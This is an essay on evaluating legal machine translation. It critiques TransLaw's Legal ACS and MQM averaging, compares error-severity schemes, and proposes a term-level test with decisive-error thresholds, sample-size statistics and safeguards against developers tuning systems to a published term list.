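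*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) uses seven language-model agents to translate judgments of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal from English into Chinese. One agent splits the judgment into sentences. Another looks up the legal terms in the Department of Justice's glossary, and a translating agent must use those translations exactly. Four reviewing agents then check meaning, terms, citations and style. The draft goes back for correction until the reviewers find nothing more to change, which took at most three rounds.

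The design accounts for the error of translating a legal term in its everyday sense. The terminology agent's instructions give "consideration" as an example of a word with a different meaning in contract law. The sample feedback for the term reviewer requires "代價" (a price paid) rather than "考慮" (thinking something over). But the term reviewer's published prompt includes only the draft and the glossary, not the English sentence, so the agent can't determine which sense the judge used. If it applied the sample feedback as a fixed rule, it would also require "代價" when translating "after careful consideration".

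To measure the glossary's contribution, Xuan and Kit removed it and scored the new output with xCOMET. The score of the open model Qwen-14B fell from 81.86 to 77.11. Two other models lost 4.6 and 4.7 points, while removing the style reviewer lowered every model's score by less than one point. The glossary clearly improves the output, but the drop doesn't show how many terms were wrong without it. Output that uses official terms also resembles the official reference translation more closely, even where another term would be just as correct.

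For the human test, ten certified legal translators scored 200 paragraphs of one criminal appeal from 2021. They compared the official translation, GPT-4o working alone and GPT-4o inside TransLaw, and gave each from 0 to 10 for accuracy of legal meaning (*A*), coherence (*C*) and style (*S*). The total is

$$\text{Legal ACS} = 0.6A + 0.3C + 0.1S$$

TransLaw scored highest on accuracy and in total, while the official translation was stronger on coherence and style. The result comes from a single judgment in one branch of law, and Xuan and Kit don't report how closely the ten translators agreed. According to their guidelines, raters were shown the official translation as a model answer, although it was one of the three versions under test. If so, raters could have recognised it.

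Xuan and Kit tried three sets of weights and found that the totals barely changed, which they took as support for the score. But this shows only that each version scored about the same on all three qualities, and the totals would have changed just as little with badly chosen weights.

### What an average hides

Suppose one translation reads beautifully but gets the key legal term wrong, and another is clumsy but legally correct.

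| | Accuracy | Coherence | Style | Legal ACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, wrong key term | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Clumsy, legally correct | 10 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 |

The polished but wrong translation scores higher, even with an accuracy score of 7, which is harsher than the guidelines require. The guidelines follow the Swiss lawyers' rules almost exactly and deduct only two points for a wrong legal term, which would give that translation 8.8.

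Giving accuracy a weight above 0.625 would reverse the order in the table. This wouldn't help much with a whole judgment, though, because a 1.8-point loss in one paragraph lowers the average over 200 paragraphs by only 0.009.

MQM has the same problem in another form, because it deducts 25 points for a critical error and 1 point for a minor one. In a text of 5,000 words, a translation with one critical error scores 99.50, while one with 26 misplaced commas scores 99.48. The European Parliament's weights only move the break-even point to 31 minor errors, since enough minor errors will outweigh a critical one under any fixed weight.

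A high average score can hide serious errors in individual documents. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested Microsoft's translation software on 34 sets of instructions for families leaving Seattle Children's Hospital. Professional translators, who didn't know which versions came from the software, graded 148 sections for the severity of their errors, with 5 as the best grade. In Spanish, the software averaged 4.66 and human translators 4.69. Yet eight of the 34 software translations (24%) contained at least one error that could affect care, compared with four of the human ones, though this difference isn't statistically significant.

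### How other schemes grade severity

Martos and colleagues graded errors by what they would do to the patient. Grade 1 errors harm the patient, grade 2 errors impair care and grade 3 errors delay it. Grades 4 and 5 cover errors with an unclear effect or none. One grade 1 error turned a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a "test tube". When translators couldn't judge the clinical effect, two paediatricians regraded the error and settled any disagreement by discussion. Legal evaluations could divide the work the same way, since a translator can spot a changed meaning without knowing how it would affect a litigant.

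Instructions for language-model judges often define severity by how the text reads. *TQLite* (2026), in which large models label errors to train a faster evaluator, reserves "critical" for errors that inhibit comprehension and "major" for those that disrupt the flow. Translating a legal term in its everyday sense does neither, so a judge that followed these definitions literally would call the error minor. The prompt in *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) is better suited to law because it counts an error as critical if it could cause harm and has a separate label for a term that is technically correct but wrong for the field. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) ranks incorrect key terminology above awkward phrasing, alongside significant mistranslations and grammatical errors that change the meaning.

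The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) grades errors by whether they stop a translation from fulfilling its purpose. In the final draft of ISO 5060, *Translation services — Evaluation of translation output — General guidance* (2023), a minor error doesn't, a major error can, and a critical error does. The standard covers unedited machine translation, but only when people do the evaluating. Carina Balbo of the Association of Translation Companies explains in *ISO 5060:2024* that clients and translation companies decide what is critical, and that nobody can obtain certification under the standard. A court could therefore adopt the standard and treat certain legal errors as critical, but it would have to define those errors itself.

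ISO 20771, *Legal translation — Requirements* (2020), sets qualifications for translators and revisers but has no severity scale for errors. A translator or reviser needs, for example, a law degree and three years' full-time experience in legal translation, and the reviser must compare the whole translation with the source. The standard excludes machine translation, even after a person has corrected it. Germany's standards body refused to adopt the standard, according to the translation news site Slator. It may also be withdrawn. A vote on withdrawal closed on 12 August 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, which still lists the standard as published.

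The scheme closest to what a court needs comes from Transius, the Geneva centre. *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics* (Prieto Ramos, 2023) gives errors 1, 2, 3 or 5 penalty points, and a critical error can disqualify the text whatever its total. In its example of a critical error, interest of $870,941 becomes 870.94 million dollars. Averaging over a long text can still hide a major error, which is one grade lower. A reversed condition in a definition, for example, adds three points. In a 5,000-word text that is 0.6 points per thousand words, which falls in the "excellent" band, although the description of the "poor" band mentions a single major error.

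| Scheme | What makes an error severe | Can one error fail the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Martos and colleagues | harm to the patient or to care | the study also counted documents with at least one such error |
| *TQLite* | the reader can't understand the text | no such rule in its definitions |
| ISO 5060 | the text can't serve its purpose | if the client decides so |
| Prieto Ramos | the text may be unfit for use or carry legal, political or economic risks | yes, if critical |
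| ISO 20771 | no scale | not applicable |

### A proposed measure

No published scheme combines all the necessary parts. The measure proposed here borrows most of them and adds what is specific to law, but nobody has tested the combination.

| Part | Borrowed from | New in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A list of terms | glossary checks | only semi-technical terms, with everyday uses of the same words as controls |
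| Acceptable translations | DiBiMT's lists of good and bad translations, and comparative law | a separate list for each jurisdiction and purpose, with a date |
| A verdict on each occurrence | *TermJudge* | a separate count for the everyday sense |
| Severity | Martos and colleagues, ISO 5060 | grades defined by legal consequence |
| A threshold | Prieto Ramos's disqualifying errors | a limit on the error rate as well as on single errors |
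| Expert adjudication | Martos and colleagues, the Swiss lawyers | agreement reported for the errors alone |

The evaluator gives each occurrence one of six verdicts: acceptable, everyday sense, wrong legal term, invented literal rendering, unexplained foreign word, or missing. She consults the list but may accept a translation that isn't on it. A person should confirm the everyday-sense verdicts, because the language model in *TermJudge* labelled such errors unreliably.

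She then grades each error by asking what a reader who relied on the translation would get wrong:

- **Decisive:** who won, what the court ordered, or what the reader may or must do and by when.
- **Material:** the reason for the decision or the law behind it.
- **Slight:** nothing lasting, because the rest of the document makes the meaning clear.

The results stay separate instead of merging into one score. They are the rate of everyday-sense errors, the number of decisive errors of any kind (*D*), and an ordinary quality score for everything else (*Q*). A court would publish a translation only if

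$$D = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad Q \ge Q_{\min}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is its pass mark for general quality. Since both conditions must hold, fluent prose can't compensate for a decisive error.

### One order, marked

A woman in Spain has sued an American company. The court issues this invented order:

> The defendant's motion to dismiss is granted. After careful consideration of the papers, the court finds that the complaint alleges no consideration for the defendant's promise. The complaint is dismissed without prejudice. Each party shall bear its own costs.

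"Without prejudice" means that she may bring the claim again. An invented machine translation reads:

> Se estima la moción de desestimación de la demandada. Tras examinar detenidamente los escritos, el tribunal concluye que la demanda no alega consideración alguna por la promesa. Se desestima la demanda sin prejuicios. Cada parte asumirá sus propias costas.

The Spanish is fluent, but in it she reads that her claim shows no regard for the promise and that the court dismissed the claim "without bias".

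| Source term | Translation | Verdict for a reader in Spain | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| motion | moción | wrong legal term, since in Spain it suggests a vote in parliament | slight |
| complaint (twice) | demanda | acceptable | none |
| consideration (contract) | consideración | everyday sense | material |
| prejudice | prejuicios | everyday sense | decisive |
| costs | costas | acceptable | none |
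| consideration (control) | examinar detenidamente | acceptable | none |

The translation gives two of the six legal occurrences their everyday sense. It fails because one of those errors is decisive, since the claimant could reasonably conclude that she has lost for good and let the time limit for a new claim pass. Under Legal ACS, two wrong terms would reduce accuracy to 6 and leave a total of 7.6 if coherence and style were perfect. If the order came at the end of a 5,000-word decision that was otherwise translated flawlessly, two major errors would leave an MQM score of 99.8, above the 99.5 that a legal client might require.

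Puerto Rico's courts work in Spanish with American-style procedure, and "moción" is their normal term for "motion". They also say "sin perjuicio" for "without prejudice", which differs from the machine's "sin prejuicios" by two swapped letters and a plural ending. A reader in San Juan would need a different list. In Spain, a translator would do better to spell out that the claimant may sue again.

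The severity of an error also depends on the rest of the document. If the order had added, in correct Spanish, that the plaintiff could file a new complaint within 21 days, the error with "prejudice" would be slight. Severity depends on the reader's purpose too. A student reading the order to learn contract law would find the error with "consideration" decisive, so the evaluator has to decide who the reader is before grading.

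### How many occurrences to check

A court deciding whether to adopt a system needs an error rate, and finding no errors in a small sample doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent occurrences is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

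A sample of 300 occurrences without an error therefore supports only the conclusion that the rate is below about 1%. To support a rate below 0.1%, evaluators need 3,000 clean occurrences. They need more if they find any errors:

| Errors found | Occurrences needed for a limit of 1% | Occurrences needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |
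| 3 | about 775 | about 7,750 |

If each judgment contains ten semi-technical terms used in their legal sense, then at an error rate of 1%, about one judgment in ten would have at least one error, and 100,000 judgments would contain 10,000 errors. At 0.1%, about one judgment in a hundred would have an error, and there would be 1,000 errors in all. A court with that many judgments has good reason to demand the larger sample, at least for terms whose mistranslation is often decisive.

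These figures assume independent trials, but repeated uses of one term are not independent. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where *m* is the number of occurrences of each term and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. With 30 terms that occur ten times each and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 300 occurrences are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, so finding no errors supports only an error rate below 5 or 6%. Evaluators should therefore prefer many terms from many judgments to many repetitions of a few terms.

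The limit also has to allow for errors that reviewers miss. If they catch a share *s* of the errors, it rises to about $3/(ns)$. With *s* at one half, finding no errors in 300 occurrences supports an error rate below about 2%. Planting known errors in the sample would give an estimate of *s*, and a court could test its reviewers this way.

### Would lawyers agree on the verdicts?

Lawyers who grade whole translations often disagree, as the Swiss lawyers did. Radiologists agreed even less in *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), where eight of them compared German radiology reports with DeepL's English versions, graded each translation from 1 to 5, and corrected whatever they thought wrong. On the 30 reports that all eight read, their agreement on the grades was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.078), but they changed the text in similar ways,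 with an average BLEU score of 83 between their corrected versions. That score somewhat overstates their agreement, because all eight started from the same translation and left much of it alone. But they also often corrected the same error in different words, which lowers the score.

People who can't agree whether a translation deserves a 3 or a 4 may still agree on which phrase is wrong, which is a reason to ask lawyers for a verdict on each term instead of a grade for the page. The average grade, 3.73 out of 5, also hid some alarming mistakes. In one report, "Mehrsklerosierung", an increased hardening of tissue, was translated as "multiple sclerosis". None of the automatic methods, which included judges running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, reliably identified the reports that needed review, though the test was small, with 30 reports.

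Verdicts on rare errors need a suitable measure of agreement. Suppose two lawyers check 100 occurrences, and each marks two errors but not the same two. They agree on 96 of the 100, which sounds excellent, yet they don't agree on a single error. A better figure is

$$\text{agreement on errors} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

where *a* is the number of errors that both marked, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them marked. In this example it is zero. A court should report this figure from before the lawyers discuss their verdicts, because the discussion will remove most of the disagreement.

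Some disputes will remain. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), specialists in ancient Greek marked translations of the physician Galen with an adapted form of MQM, and the paper acknowledges that the scheme doesn't settle which of several interpretations is right. The same applies to "causa" and "contraprestación". A court can handle this by reporting two error rates, one that counts disputed cases as errors and one that doesn't. The gap should be small for everyday-sense errors, which lawyers can recognise without agreeing on the best translation. Lawyers will probably disagree more about how severe an error is than about whether it is an error, because judging severity can mean predicting, for example, whether a litigant would have missed a deadline.

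### What would it cost?

Sin and colleagues report that Hong Kong's Judiciary has called translating all its judgments "unnecessary, unrealistic and not cost-effective". A court with that view may also be reluctant to pay lawyers to check the translation of legal terms, but the cost of testing a system doesn't grow with the number of judgments it translates. If two lawyers each spend two minutes on each occurrence of a term, a sample of 300 occurrences takes 20 hours of lawyers' time and a sample of 3,000 takes 200. At an assumed US$100 an hour, the smaller test costs about US$2,000. Xuan and Kit estimate that having a person edit the machine translation of one 11,585-word judgment costs about US$460, so the smaller test costs about as much as editing four or five such judgments.

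Testing time grows with the number of languages and software updates. India's Supreme Court has translations in 18 languages, so the smaller test would take 360 hours in total, and each major update would require another test. A court could save time by using the 3,000-occurrence test only for a new system and a smaller one after updates.

Qualified people may be harder to find than money, especially for smaller languages. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) suggests having available bilingual reviewers mark errors and combining their work with the opinions of subject experts who read only the translation. Those experts would notice a phrase that no lawyer uses, but they could easily accept a mistranslation that reads sensibly, such as a sentence about boarding ships. The list of terms allows a better division of work. Lawyers record each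 term's legal sense, acceptable translations and everyday translation once, and bilingual reviewers without legal training then compare each occurrence with the entry. The reviewers send only doubtful cases and the grading of severity back to a lawyer, much as the Seattle translators referred doubtful cases to paediatricians.

### Tuning systems to the list

Once a list of test terms is public, developers can train on it or add its terms to a glossary, and the error rate on those terms will fall. Readers benefit because terms such as "leave" and "prejudice" will be translated correctly more often. But the error rate on listed terms then becomes a less reliable guide to the error rate on other legal terms. A system with no errors on 3,000 occurrences of well-known terms may still mistranslate a term that nobody thought to list.

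A court can limit this by dividing the list at random, publishing one half and keeping the other secret. If a system gets 0.2% of the published terms wrong and 3% of the secret ones, the second figure is the better guide to unlisted terms, and the gap would suggest that someone tuned the system to the published terms. Keeping the other half secret from the developers is difficult if the court tests through a supplier's online service, because the supplier receives every test sentence. Mixing the test sentences with ordinary court work would make them harder to identify.

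Testing everyday uses of the same words guards against a cruder form of tuning, in which a system translates every "consideration" as "contraprestación". Evaluators should report the error rates for everyday and legal uses side by side, because a court that saw only one rate could choose a system that had reduced one kind of error by making more of the other.
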